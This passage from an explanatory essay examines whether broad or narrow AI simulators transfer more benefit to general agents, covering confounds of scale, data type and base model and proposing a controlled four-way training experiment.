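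Scale confounds comparisons between broad and narrow simulators. OpenWAM has about 6 billion parameters, at least 300 times as many as the grid models discussed earlier. Suppose a broad simulator trained with 1,000 units of computing power improves a general agent by ten percentage points on unrelated tasks, and a narrow one trained with 10 units improves it by one. The broad simulator produces more spillover in total, but only a tenth as much per unit of computing power. Without a comparison at equal scale, a developer can't predict how much spillover the narrow model would produce if it were larger.

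Simulators also differ in their type of data, which affects how easily other AI systems can reuse them. A video model of a single warehouse might therefore transfer better than a numerical model of an entire national economy. The base model may matter even more. OnlineWM, OpenWAM, SIMA 2 and Centaur all started from large general models, whereas GridSFM and Comet started from random weights. When a fine-tuned simulator does well outside its domain, most of that performance may come from the base model.

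OpenWAM's equal-budget experiment offers a way to separate these factors. Researchers could make four copies of one base model. They would train the first on video from a single warehouse, the second on the same number of hours from thousands of places, and the third on ordinary video without recorded actions. The fourth would get no extra training. They would then test all four on the same tasks, including some unrelated to robots. Repeating the experiment with randomly initialized networks would show how much of any transfer depends on the base model.

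Until someone runs such a test, the evidence supports only the limited conclusion that broad physical simulators probably do more for general AI than numerical models of a single system, because developers build them to train general agents and they share data formats with those agents. It's much less clear that breadth of subject is the cause. OnlineWM trained its model in only one game, and the model appears to have improved at following commands in scenes that look nothing like that game.
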